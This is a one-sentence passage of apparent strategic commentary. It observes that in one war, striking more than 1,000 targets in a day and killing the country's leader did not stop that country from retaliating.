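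The war is only one case, but it shows that striking more than 1,000 targets in a day, and killing a country's leader in those strikes, does not guarantee that the country will be unable to retaliate.
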